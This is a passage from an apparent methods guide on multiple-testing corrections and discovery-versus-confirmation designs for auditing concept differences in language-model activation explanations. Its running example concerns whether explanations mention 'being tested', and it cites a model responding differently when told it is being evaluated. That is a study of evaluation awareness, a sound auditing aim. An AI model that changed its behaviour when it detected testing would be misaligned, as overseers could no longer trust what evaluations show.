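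Benjamini-Hochberg also keeps its guarantee under a form of positive dependence in which small p-values tend to occur together, but its false positives then come in groups. If all 500 concepts were copies of one another and none differed in frequency between the two sets, the procedure would report all 500 in 5% of studies and none in the rest. The false discovery rate would be exactly 5%, but an auditor would probably find the long list convincing. Ten related concepts on a shortlist may therefore reflect a single chance result, and the auditor should count them as one finding.

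Other concepts exclude each other. If a grader assigns every explanation exactly one main topic, more explanations about cooking leave fewer about everything else. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022) show in *Multiple testing under negative dependence* that such negative dependence matters little in practice. They study the Simes test, which rejects the hypothesis that no concept differs if any p-value is within its Benjamini-Hochberg limit. When that hypothesis is true, the test's error rate is the probability that Benjamini-Hochberg reports anything. For negatively dependent p-values and a 5% target, this rate is at most 5.6%, however many concepts there are. If the p-values could depend on each other in any way, it could be as high as 34% for 500 concepts (5% × 6.79).

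Benjamini-Yekutieli protects against that worst case, but Chi and colleagues have rarely seen anyone use it, because it misses so many real differences. Their own result leaves two gaps. Most concept lists contain both synonyms and concepts that exclude each other, and for such mixtures their guarantee holds only for extremely small error rates. Two-sided tests can also turn negative dependence into positive. If every explanation has exactly one of two topics, a rise in one is a fall in the other, so both get the same two-sided p-value. Statisticians conjecture that the Simes test keeps to its stated error rate for two-sided tests of normally distributed data, but have not proved it.

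Benjamini-Hochberg is a reasonable default for a shortlist. An auditor who needs a guarantee that holds however the tests depend on each other can use Holm for a short list of differences and Benjamini-Yekutieli for a long one.

### Correction cannot repair a wrong test

Every procedure so far assumes that the individual p-values are right. Suppose that none of the 500 concepts truly differs between conditions and that each has a design effect of 6.8, as "being tested" did in the unpaired analysis. A test that treats explanations as independent then underestimates the standard error by a factor of √6.8, or about 2.6.

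At the 5% level, this test flags a concept if the estimated difference is at least 1.96 of the test's standard errors from zero. The true standard error is 2.6 times as large, so this threshold is only 1.96/2.6 = 0.75 true standard errors. Chance alone produces an estimate beyond that threshold 45% of the time, so the test flags about 226 of the 500 concepts. Bonferroni raises the threshold to 3.89 of the test's standard errors, but this is still only 1.49 true standard errors, and the test flags about 68 concepts.

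| Procedure at 5% | False positives with a correct test | False positives with the independence-based test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 25 | 226 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | usually none | about 183 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | usually none | about 114 |
| Holm | usually none | about 70 |
| Bonferroni | usually none | about 68 |

The figures for the middle three procedures assume that the concepts are independent. All the concepts in the last column are false, so the false discovery rate is practically 100% even for the procedures designed to hold it at 5%.

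The most extreme false positive among the 500 would typically have a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁶, which most readers would take as proof. A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, as Bestgen's word comparisons showed.

In practice, the design effect varies between concepts. If half of the concepts had a design effect of 1 and the other half 12.6, about 68 would again pass the Bonferroni correction, but nearly all of them would come from the second half. The test would then select concepts for being unevenly spread over prompts, regardless of any effect of the condition. The auditor therefore has to choose the right unit before correcting for the number of concepts.

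### The Westfall-Young method

The Westfall-Young method controls the family-wise error rate and uses the actual correlations between concepts instead of assuming the worst. It extends the sign-flip test to the whole list:

1. Calculate a test statistic for every concept, such as the absolute value of the paired t.
2. Choose a random sign for each prompt pair and apply it to all 500 concepts at once.
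3. Recalculate all 500 statistics and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat many times.

The largest values show how extreme the most extreme concept on the list tends to be when the condition has no effect. A concept's adjusted p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest statistic is at least as large as that concept's statistic in the real data.

```
D = table of A minus B mention shares
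    (one row per prompt pair, one column per concept)
t[c] = absolute t statistic of column c, for every concept c
count[c] = 0 for every concept c
repeat R times:
    for each row of D, choose +1 or -1 with equal probability
    multiply the whole row by its sign
    M = largest absolute t statistic over all columns
    for every concept c:
        if M >= t[c]:
            count[c] = count[c] + 1
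adjusted_p[c] = (count[c] + 1) / (R + 1)
```

Each repetition starts from the original table. A column with no differences gets a t of zero. The t statistic puts common and rare concepts on a similar scale. With the simple difference, a few concepts with large random swings would determine the cutoff for all the others.

Applying the same signs to every concept preserves the correlations between concepts. Suppose the auditor adds a synonym of "being tested" to the worked example, with the same counts for every prompt. Bonferroni for two concepts would double the p-value from 0.106 to 0.213. With Westfall-Young it stays at 0.106, because both concepts always have the same t, so adding the copy never changes the largest absolute t. Adding a concept whose differences are the exact opposite of those for "being tested" would also leave the p-value unchanged, because the method uses absolute values.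 If the auditor chose new signs for each concept, the copy would act as an unrelated concept and the advantage over Bonferroni would disappear.

Meinshausen and colleagues simulated lists of 100 to 10,000 tests, of which ten had a real difference. Westfall-Young found between 20% and 250% more of the real differences than Holm did, with the largest gains for long lists with strong correlations. Meinshausen and colleagues also prove that, for very long lists in which correlations stay within small blocks and few differences are real, no other single threshold with the same family-wise error rate does noticeably better. Correlations between related tests in their simulations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.99, so an auditor whose concepts are less correlated should expect a smaller gain.

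The method's full guarantee requires that the concepts without a real difference vary together in the same way whether or not other concepts truly differ. This holds if each concept's statistic depends only on that concept's own mentions and the condition labels. Dividing each concept's mentions by the total for all 500 concepts would violate this requirement, because a real rise in one concept would lower the shares of the others.

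Llinares López and colleagues recommend about 10,000 repetitions, although 1,000 can be enough when computing time is limited. With Bonferroni, a concept's p-value can reach the limit of 0.0001 only if the test uses at least 9,999 random sign patterns. The *evalci* comparison seems to have had a similar restriction. The smallest p-value that about 10,000 permutations can give is 0.0001, and multiplying it by the 36 comparisons gives 0.0036, which was the adjusted p-value for five of the eight gaps.

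### Rare concepts and small studies

With twelve pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value possible from listing every sign pattern is about 0.00049. This is almost five times the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0001 for 500 concepts, so no concept can reach significance, however large its effect. To get below the threshold, a concept needs at least 15 pairs with a non-zero difference, all in the same direction.

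Benjamini-Hochberg can report concepts only if several pass together, so it would miss a single concept with a perfectly consistent effect. The smallest possible p-value first falls within its limit at rank five, where the limit is 0.0005, so the shortest list it can report has five concepts, all with that p-value. It can report a concept with the next smallest p-value, 0.00098, only if at least ten concepts have p-values at or below 0.00098.

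This feature of Benjamini-Hochberg helped Gjølbye and colleagues, who compared how different models arrange the same words. They used the same 1,000 random relabellings for every comparison, and each observed score was higher than all of its relabelled scores. Every comparison therefore had the smallest possible p-value, about 0.001, and all of them passed Benjamini-Hochberg. Under Bonferroni, a result with that p-value can pass only if there are at most 50 comparisons.

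A t-test can give smaller p-values. With twelve pairs, a t of about 5.9 gives a p-value of 0.0001. But a p-value that small is reliable only if the differences are normally distributed far out in the tails, and twelve pairs are too few to check this. Meinshausen and his co-authors consider such small p-values more trustworthy when they come from a permutation or rank test.

Westfall-Young can sometimes make a significant result possible in a small study if the concepts are closely related. One version of the method keeps the smallest p-value from each repetition instead of the largest t. Suppose the 500 concepts form 100 groups of perfect synonyms, and each concept differs in all twelve pairs. For each group, only one sign pattern and its mirror image give the smallest possible p-value. At most 100 of the 2,048 mirror pairs therefore give that p-value for at least one group. A concept whose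 differences all have the same sign then has an adjusted p-value of at most 100/2,048 = 0.049. With 500 unrelated concepts, it would be about 0.22.

Rare concepts can also distort a ranking. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ranked the features of sparse autoencoders by how much more common a token was when the feature was active than in the text as a whole. The top twelve features responded to tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the test data, too few for the planned follow-up experiment. Ranking by how often a feature was active instead favored features that were active almost everywhere and whose most typical token was "the". An auditor can avoid both problems by stating in the plan how many inputs must mention a concept, counted over both conditions together.

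### Tarone's method

If a concept cannot reach significance, testing it cannot produce a false positive, and the auditor does not need to correct for it. Tarone turned this observation into a procedure in 1990:

1. For each concept, calculate the smallest p-value it could have. In a sign-flip test, this depends only on the number of pairs in which the concept differs.
2. For each divisor K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, count the concepts whose smallest possible p-value is at most 0.05/K.
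3. Stop at the first K that is at least as large as this count.
4. Report the concepts whose actual p-values are at most 0.05/K.

Suppose a study tests 500 concepts on 40 prompt pairs. Of these concepts, 380 are rare and differ between versions in at most 9 pairs, while the other 120 differ in at least 13. A rare concept cannot have a p-value below 2/2⁹ = 0.0039, but each of the other 120 can reach 2/2¹³ = 0.00024 or less. At K = 120, the limit is 0.05/120 = 0.00042. Exactly 120 concepts can reach it, so the procedure stops there. For any smaller K, the limit is higher, so at least 120 concepts can reach it, which is more than K.

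The divisor therefore falls from 500 to 120, which raises the limit about fourfold. Concepts that differ in 13 or 14 pairs benefit most. They could never have passed Bonferroni's limit of 0.0001, but they can pass this one if all or nearly all their differences have the same sign.

The method is valid because the number of pairs in which a concept differs does not indicate which version mentions it more. Flipping the signs leaves that number unchanged. Dropping concepts because the overall difference between A and B looks small would be invalid, because the auditor would be using the result of the test to choose what to test.

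Significant pattern mining extends this idea to lists of candidates that are too long to write out. The candidates are combinations of concepts, such as a benchmark and lettered options mentioned in the same explanation. A list of 500 concepts has 124,750 possible pairs and about 20.7 million possible triples. *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024) notes that Bonferroni and Holm have little power when they correct for this many candidates. The LAMP algorithm (2013) made Tarone's method practical for such searches. Adding a concept to a combination can never make it occur in more inputs, so once a combination is too rare to be significant, the software can skip every longer combination that contains it.

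LAMP does not account for correlations between patterns. Llinares López and colleagues found that its true family-wise error rate was between a half and a hundredth of the target, depending on the dataset, so it probably missed many real patterns. Their algorithm combines Tarone's idea with Westfall-Young permutations and ran up to a thousand times faster than an earlier program that did the same. These programs require independent objects, each with one class label and a yes or no for every pattern. An auditor should therefore enter whole inputs, because single explanations are the wrong unit, and should use independent groups, because the shuffling in these programs does not keep prompt pairs together.

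### Counting every test

There are often more tests than concepts. Suppose an auditor checks 500 concepts at three layers and four token positions, with two graders, for three pairs of conditions. The auditor then runs 500 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 36,000 tests. Without correction, up to 1,800 would be significant by chance. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0000014, and a concept would need at least 21 pairs with differences in the same direction to reach it.

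Even an auditor with a single concept has 72 combinations to choose from. If there were no real difference and their tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% would be 97.5%. Neighbouring layers and positions give similar results, so the true chance is lower, but reporting only the best combination would still be misleading.

The correction should count every test that was run, including any left out of the final report. The *evalci* comparison discusses only the eight gaps between neighbouring models, but the ranking involves all 36 pairs, so the library corrects for 36. Trying several measures, or several analyses of the same data, also adds to the count. When *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* compared six real models, five of the 15 pairs were significant without correction and three with it. One of those three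 was not significant under a mixed model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

Splitting the tests into groups and correcting within each group can also hide how many tests were run. With ten independent groups, each held to a family-wise error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive across all the groups is about 40%. Correcting separately makes sense when the groups are meant to answer separate questions. Gjølbye and colleagues, for example, apply Benjamini-Hochberg separately to each of two measures of similarity. But an auditor who plans to highlight whichever layer gives the best results needs to correct across all the layers.

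Printing the complete results lets readers see how many comparisons there were. Blasi Núñez and colleagues do this when they check whether a verbalizer reaches the answer to a word analogy, such as "queen", only by first naming a word from the question and then moving to a related one. Their table lists the rates for every model and token position. In all the models, explanations that mentioned neither of the two added question words named the answer more often (91 to 95%) than explanations overall did (80 to 87%). This consistency across models is more persuasive than the largest single difference would have been.

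The simplest way to reduce the number of tests is to choose one layer, one position and one grader in the plan, based on a trial with other prompts. If the auditor has no reason to prefer one layer, they can average the mention rates over layers before testing, which leaves one test per concept. An auditor interested in individual layers can give each combination of concept and layer its own column in the Westfall-Young table. Layers that give nearly the same results then add little to the correction, because their test statistics become extreme under the same sign patterns.

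## Testing concepts that were found in the same explanations

Corrections for multiple tests depend on how many concepts the auditor considered. An auditor who reads the explanations and writes down whatever seems to differ cannot say what that number is. Suppose they read all 480 explanations in the worked example, notice that "a strict grader" comes up more often in version A, and test only that concept. The report would list one test, although the auditor could have noticed and tested any of several hundred other ideas if it had happened to differ by chance.

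The auditor also chose the concept because its frequency differed between the two sets, so it will differ again in a test on the same explanations. If none of 500 candidate concepts truly differs and their tests are independent, the chance that every p-value is above x is (1 − x)⁵⁰⁰. This equals one half at x = 0.0014, so the smallest p-value has a median of 0.0014. Correcting only for the shortlist does not solve the problem. An auditor who picks the ten concepts with the smallest p-values and tests them on the same data at a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005 still has a 92% chance of at least one false positive.

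*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong, Grimmer, Roberts and Stewart, 2022) makes the general argument that a coding scheme learned from a set of texts can fit chance features of those texts. The scheme can also depend on which texts were in which condition. Moving one text to the other condition might then change how researchers code all the others, leaving no fixed outcome to compare between conditions. The paper recommends developing the scheme on one sample and applying it unchanged to another.

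### Ways of generating candidates

An auditor can avoid a fixed list of ideas by counting every word and phrase in the texts. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, called this the open-vocabulary approach. They analysed 700 million words, phrases and topics from the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers who had taken personality tests. Neurotic people, for example, used the phrase "sick of" disproportionately often. A topic is a cluster of related words, and an auditor could likewise group "exam format", "graded question" and "test-style prompt" into one concept. *The online language of work-personal conflict* notes that such methods also pick up slang and emoticons, which fixed word lists tend to miss. Software can build the list without being given the condition each text came from.

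A language model can also propose differences directly. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 five texts from each of two groups and asked how the groups differed. They repeated this with other samples until they had 60 descriptions. A second model checked each description on 400 random pairs of texts, and the system returned the best five. They tested the system on 54 datasets whose differences people had already described. The best version produced a description with the same or nearly the same meaning as the human one for 76% of the datasets, compared with 7% for a smaller GPT-3 without extra training or the checking step.

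These percentages measure how often the system recovers a known difference, but not how often it would report one between groups that don't differ. The system also picked most of its example texts with a classifier trained to tell the groups apart, which helps it find differences but makes the groups look more distinct than they are.

Sparse autoencoders offer a third source of candidates. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that they are better than other methods at listing unknown concepts, though other methods can do as well with concepts that researchers already know. One example is HypotheSAEs, which Movva and colleagues published in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how it turns each text into a list of feature activations, uses a statistical model to select the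 features that best predict the label, and has a language model describe them. The selection step can also account for other variables, which for an auditor might include explanation length. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mentions two of the method's findings: news items that mention surprise or shock get more engagement, and restaurant reviews that mention food safety tend to have lower ratings.

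Because HypotheSAEs uses the labels to choose features, an ordinary p-value from the same texts would be too small. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) avoids this by testing generated hypotheses on held-out data. It counts a hypothesis as valid only if the hypothesis helps predict the outcome in a regression, at the 5% level after Bonferroni correction. The paper's "false discovery rate" is the share of accepted hypotheses that experts reject, so it measures expert disagreement rather than whether results are due to chance.

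In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ranked features by how much more often they occurred in one dataset than in another. They started with 61,521 labelled features, wrote new labels for the top 200, and had a language model turn these into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checked every response for each hypothesised property. In one comparison, they gave 2,000 coding problems to Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a message that it was being evaluated. With the message, structured thinking was 19 percentage points more common and formal definitions 18 points more common.

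The judge can catch a badly labelled feature, but it reads the same responses the hypothesis came from, so it cannot remove chance differences between those responses. This hardly matters here because the samples are large. With 2,000 independent responses per condition, a 19-point difference is at least 12 standard errors, while the most extreme of 61,521 independent features with no real difference would typically be about 4.4 standard errors from zero. With 12 or 40 prompt pairs, picking out the most extreme features can easily produce a chance difference as large as a real one.

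### Discovering on some inputs and confirming on others

The most flexible valid procedure uses separate inputs for finding concepts and for testing them. Suppose an auditor randomly splits 40 prompt pairs into a discovery half and a confirmation half. In the discovery half, the auditor can do anything, including reading explanations with the labels visible, asking several language models for differences, and trying many definitions. They then write down ten concepts with exact grading instructions and apply these unchanged to the confirmation half.

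The confirmation half involves only ten tests, however many ideas the auditor considered in the discovery half, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005. A concept can reach this threshold in a sign-flip test only if it differs in at least nine of the 20 pairs. If all 20 differences had the same size, at least 17 would need to have the same sign, because the p-value is 0.003 for a 17-to-3 split and 0.012 for a 16-to-4 split.

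The auditor has to split the explanations by input. If they instead put ten of the 20 explanations for each version in each half, both halves would contain the same prompts. Each half would probably show about seven mentions against none for prompt 1 of the worked example. In that dataset, about 80% of the variance in the estimated difference comes from which prompts are in the sample. The two halves would share that part, so their estimates would have a correlation of about 0.67 even if wording had no average effect. The second half would then often seem to confirm a difference that arose by chance from the choice of the twelve prompts. If prompts come from templates, all prompts from the same template should go in the same half.

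In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) follow this rule to compare the responses of an original model with those of a modified one. They group related prompts into contexts, then split each context into a discovery side and a test side, keeping all responses to the same prompt together. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from the discovery side and proposes one difference per context. Another model then scores how well responses from the test side fit that description, without being told which model wrote them. The researchers compare the scores with a rank-based test and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 5% false discovery rate.

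The method was tested on three kinds of modification, using statements from 135 categories of personality and values. On average, 108 of the 135 hypotheses passed for a model trained on another model's reasoning, 41 for a model with ten edited facts, and none for a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The last result is reassuring because the system proposed 135 differences for that model too. On another set of prompts, however, about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed for the Harry Potter model, so the result depends on which prompts the auditor uses. The rank test assumes independent scores, so an auditor with several explanations per prompt should average their scores first.

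A hypothesis can pass without naming the right concept. In another experiment, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a model to act out a known persona and looked for differences on prompts about other traits. Almost 99% of contexts produced a hypothesis that passed, but only 65% produced one that matched the persona. The others usually described related but less specific traits. Passing a test on new prompts shows that a description helps tell the conditions apart, but a description with several parts can do this even if some parts are wrong.

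Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, estimated how many discoveries are false when there is no confirmation step. They ran several systems in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as dishes for which that model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The systems themselves decided what counted as a discovery. The researchers then tested each discovery again with 100 new queries. The estimated false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to 95%.

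The researchers then gave each system half of its queries for discovery and used the other half to test what it found. This reduced the false discovery rate to around the 10% target on average, but the rate stayed above the target on some tasks, possibly because some hypotheses were too vague to test properly. The systems also made 36% fewer true discoveries for the same total number of queries. These experiments were on text and images that models produced for users, so the exact rates may not carry over to explanations of activations.

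### Why estimates from the discovery half are too large

Choosing the concepts with the largest differences also favors those whose differences are large by chance. Suppose each concept's differences vary between pairs as much as those in the worked example, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. With 20 pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is 4.7 points. The largest of 500 mean differences would then typically be about 15 points even if no concept truly differed, and the same concept's expected difference in the confirmation half would be zero.

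Selection also exaggerates real differences. If a concept's true difference is 10 points, its observed difference in the discovery half must be about 11 points for it to rank among the top ten of 500. When it does rank there, its observed difference averages about 14 points. The auditor should therefore report the estimates from the confirmation half for all ten concepts. Reporting only those that pass the 0.005 threshold would again favor estimates that chance had inflated.

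In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a system on 675 pairs of text collections, such as reviews of an airline and reviews of its low-cost subsidiary. The system used half of each collection to propose differences and filtered them on that same half with a threshold of 0.001, which left 3,296. Testing them all with human graders would have cost too much, so the researchers chose 21 that were relevant, easy to judge and likely to be confirmed. They tested each on fewer than 200 texts from the held-out half, and 13 of the 21 remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 10%.

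For five of these 13 differences, the paper gives the estimates from both halves. They average 25 percentage points in the discovery half and 11 in the held-out half. Part of the drop may come from the change of grader, since a language model graded the first half and people graded the second. The 10% false discovery rate applies only to the 21 hand-picked differences, not to the other 3,275. The eight differences that failed may still be real, because 200 texts may be too few to detect a small difference.

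### Repeating the whole discovery with shuffled labels

Splitting leaves only half of the inputs for the test. A permutation test can use all of them if the computer repeats the discovery itself for every shuffle. This extends the Westfall-Young method, which keeps the same list of concepts throughout, to a list that changes with the labels:

1. Run the full discovery on the real labels: propose concepts, grade every explanation for each one, and calculate the test statistics. Record the largest.
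2. For each prompt pair, swap the labels A and B with probability one half, keeping all explanations of each version together.
3. Run the same discovery from the beginning on the relabelled data, and record its largest statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the largest statistic is at least as large as the real one. Add 1 to both this count and the number of repetitions, and divide.

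Each relabelled run searches for striking differences in the same way as the real run, so the test doesn't require knowing how many concepts the language model considered. If the strongest concept in the real run is stronger than the strongest concept in each of 99 relabelled runs, the p-value is 0.01. Testing the real run's concept on relabelled data without a new search would bring back the original problem.

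The discovery has to be fully automatic, because a person who has read the explanations with their real labels cannot forget them before reading the shuffled ones. The language model should start each run without memory of the others, and the auditor should fix the prompts and settings before the first run. Improving a prompt because the real run gave dull results would make the comparison unfair.

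The computing cost can be moderate because the auditor doesn't need new explanations. Pope and colleagues report that generating and validating one hypothesis costs about $0.09. At that price, a run with 135 hypotheses costs about $12, and 99 more runs would cost about $1,200. Grading every explanation for every new concept could cost much more.

The method's guarantee is clearest for the claim that the two conditions differ in some way. Claims about particular concepts need more care because shuffling removes all the differences at once. If benchmark prompts do lead to more mentions of lettered options, the real run may produce many concepts related to format, while the shuffled runs produce other concepts. The shuffled runs then show only imperfectly how a concept without a real difference would behave in the real run. An auditor who wants to name a concept with confidence should confirm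 it on new inputs.

### Building the vocabulary without the labels

The third procedure is to fix the list of concepts before comparing the conditions, and then correct for testing every concept on it. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, does this for experiments and surveys in economics. He runs each participant's text through a language model with a sparse autoencoder already trained on other data. A concept counts as present if its feature is active on any token, which gives around 10,000 yes-or-no records for each text. He tests all the concepts, although a typical experiment has only a few hundred participants.

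Without a correction, most of the results would be false discoveries. If 100 of the 10,000 concepts truly differ and the tests find them all, testing the other 9,900 at 5% would add about 495 false discoveries, or 83% of the list. Carlson's method controls the probability of k or more false discoveries, which for k = 1 is the family-wise error rate. With k = 5 and a 5% limit, there is at least a 95% chance that the list contains no more than four false discoveries. Like Westfall-Young, the method resamples the data to account for how the concepts vary together. The guarantee is approximate and applies to large samples of independent texts, so an auditor would need to enter one set of mention shares per input.

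Carlson deliberately does not filter the features by how well they predict the condition. Such a filter would narrow the search and give the researcher another choice to make, and it might remove a concept that the condition affects strongly but that explains little of the variation between conditions. An auditor can still drop rare concepts, as long as the rule for dropping them doesn't use the labels.

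The list of concepts can also come from the explanations under study, as long as the rule for making it ignores the labels. Swapping the A and B labels then leaves the list unchanged, so a permutation test with the right correction remains valid. But hiding the labels from a person or a language model may not be enough. If half the explanations describe lettered options and the other half describe friendly greetings, a reader can guess the conditions and may list concepts that seem to separate them. Using a mechanical rule or a vocabulary from other texts avoids this problem.

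### What each procedure costs

The table below compares the procedures for 40 prompt pairs, using a t-test and the standard deviation of 21 points from the worked example. The last column gives the smallest observed difference that would be significant.

| Procedure | Pairs in the test | Threshold | Difference needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One concept named in the plan | 40 | 0.05 | 7 points |
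| Label-blind list of 500 concepts | 40 | 0.0001 | 14 points |
| Ten concepts from a discovery half | 20 | 0.005 | 15 points |
| Label-blind list of 10,000 concepts | 40 | 0.000005 | 18 points |

Naming the concept in advance loses by far the least statistical power. Splitting the data loses about as much power as correcting for 500 concepts, and a real difference must also make the shortlist before it can be tested. If one concept out of 500 truly differs by 15 points, it has roughly a 37% chance of reaching the top ten in the discovery half and then passing the test in the other half. With the corrected test on all 40 pairs, it would pass about 56% of the time. With a list of 10,000 concepts, the chances fall to about 15% with splitting and 25% with correction. The main advantage of splitting is that a language model can propose concepts that are not on any list.

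An auditor who can collect more inputs later doesn't have to choose a single split. Madras and colleagues use e-values, a measure of evidence that is easy to accumulate. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so large values count against it. One way to calculate it from a p-value is:

E = κ · p^(κ − 1)

The auditor picks κ between 0 and 1 beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives E = 5. Evidence from separate batches of new inputs can be multiplied, so four batches with p = 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg, called eBH, reports the k concepts with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th value is at least:

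K / (k · α)

Here K is the number of concepts and α is the target false discovery rate. For ten concepts and a 5% target, a single concept needs an e-value of 200, which it would reach with the fourth batch. Reaching 200 in one batch would take a p-value of about 0.000006, so this conversion is inefficient for a study that ends after one test. But eBH works however the concepts are related, and the auditor can decide after each batch whether to continue.

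Ordinary eBH still requires setting a maximum number of concepts in advance. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, instead corrects for the number that the search tested. To keep this correction valid, the main version hides the model's outputs from the component that chooses what to test next and shows that component only a rough category of evidence for each hypothesis. It also stops testing a hypothesis when the evidence reaches a ceiling or after a fixed number of batches. DISCO made more true discoveries, on average over five tasks with text and images, than the other methods with the same 10% target.

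### Merging and rewording after the results

A split protects the result only if the concepts don't change after the confirmation half is graded. Suppose "exam", "benchmark" and "graded question" each have a p-value of 0.02 in the confirmation half, above the threshold of 0.005. The auditor notices that they belong together, merges them into "being assessed", and gets a p-value of 0.003. The merged concept appears to pass, but the auditor could just as easily have merged other concepts. Ten concepts can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and although many of these would make no sense, nobody ruled them out in advance.

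Rewording a concept's definition has the same effect. If the auditor tries five definitions of each concept on the confirmation half, there are 50 tests and the threshold falls to 0.001. The auditor may have a good reason to correct a definition, for example if the grader counted school exams as tests of an AI system. They can then measure the grader's errors with hand labels and correct for them, or apply the new definition to new inputs, but they should not keep whichever version gives the smaller p-value.

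The auditor should merge synonymous concepts before confirmation. The 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues sometimes reported one finding, such as a complaint about rude airline staff, twice in different words. Sending both versions to confirmation would waste one of the ten places. The auditor can merge such concepts in the discovery half, where even a choice based on the results does not invalidate the confirmation tests.

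After the test, Pope and colleagues have a language model condense the confirmed hypotheses into a few themes, such as the edited model drifting towards topics related to Albania and the USSR. The themes make a long list readable, but the false discovery rate applies only to the original hypotheses. The researchers suggest testing the themes in future work.

Carlson's method names its concepts last. This is safe because the autoencoder determines when each feature counts as present, so changing a feature's description doesn't change any numbers in the test. The description may still be wrong, in which case a correct p-value would support a claim about the wrong concept. Carlson therefore checks how well each description predicts whether the feature is present in held-out texts.

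## How many inputs and how many explanations to collect

An auditor can make a comparison more precise by adding inputs or by collecting more explanations of each input. In the worked example, 240 explanations per condition give a standard error of 6.1 percentage points if they come from 12 prompt pairs and 3.0 points if they come from 240 pairs.

### Two sources of variance

For one pair, let x_A and x_B be the two versions' true mention rates, without sampling noise. The observed difference is x_A − x_B plus that noise. With K explanations of version A, the noise in its share has a variance of x_A(1 − x_A)/K, and likewise for B. The two versions have separate explanations, so the noise variances add up. Averaging over n independent pairs divides everything by n:

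SE² = (τ² + w/K) / n

The between-pair part, τ², is the variance of x_A − x_B across pairs. The within-pair part, w, is the average of x_A(1 − x_A) + x_B(1 − x_B). More explanations per pair reduce only the term containing w, while more pairs reduce both terms. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* derives the same formula for two models that answer the same questions.

An auditor can estimate both parts from a pilot with at least two explanations per version. A version with m mentions among K explanations contributes

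m(K − m) / [K(K − 1)]

to the within part. For version A of prompt 1, this is 14 × 6/(20 × 19) = 0.221, and for version B it is 0. Adding the two versions and averaging over the twelve pairs gives w = 0.181. The observed differences have a variance of 0.0445, of which 0.181/20 = 0.0090 is sampling noise, so τ² is 0.0355. The subtraction can give a negative number in a small pilot. The auditor should then use zero, but should not conclude that pairs never differ.

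Sampling at temperature 0 removes the variance within each input, because the verbalizer then writes the same text every time. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated one explanation per token position this way in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. But *Adding Error Bars to Evals* warns that lowering the temperature can move this variance between inputs, where repeated sampling cannot reduce it. Its example uses true-or-false questions whose probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. At temperature 0, every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions rises to 1/4. A single answer per question is as noisy as before, and further answers no longer help. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average rate.

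### Ways to spend 240 explanations

The table applies the formula to the worked example.

| Pairs | Explanations per version | Explanations per condition | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 0.061 |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 0.047 |
| 60 | 4 | 240 | 0.037 |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 200 | 2,400 | 0.055 |
| 120 | 20 | 2,400 | 0.019 |

Going from 20 to 200 explanations of the same twelve pairs requires ten times as much generation and lowers the standard error by only a tenth. Even with unlimited explanations of these pairs, the standard error would stay above 0.054. For a fixed total nK, the variance is (Kτ² + w)/(nK), which is smallest at K = 1.

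*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. It simulates comparisons of two AI models against pools of human raters and finds that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible, even when the total number of responses is fixed. The choice of metric probably explains the difference, since some metrics depend on how the responses to each item are distributed, and a few responses are not enough to estimate that distribution well. A simple mention rate does not have this problem, but the meaning of the any-of-K rate changes with K.

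### Sample size for a given difference

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. For 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of pairs gives:

n = 2.80² · (τ² + w/K) / δ²

Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 35 pairs at K = 20, 42 at K = 10 and 170 at K = 1. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many pairs. The formula uses the normal distribution, and a t-test needs about two more pairs, so 37 at K = 20.

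For 500 concepts, the Bonferroni threshold is 3.89 standard errors. At that threshold, K = 20 requires about 100 pairs, or 107 with a t-test. A permutation test also needs enough pairs for its smallest possible p-value to fall below the corresponding significance level.

Counting each explanation as a separate item greatly overstates the power. For example, *evalci* calculates power with a standard formula for comparing two proportions, which assumes one score per item. An auditor who entered 240 explanations per condition as items, with rates of 20% and 10%, would get a power of about 87%. For a claim about new prompts, the twelve pairs give a power of only about a third.

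### What a small pilot can get wrong

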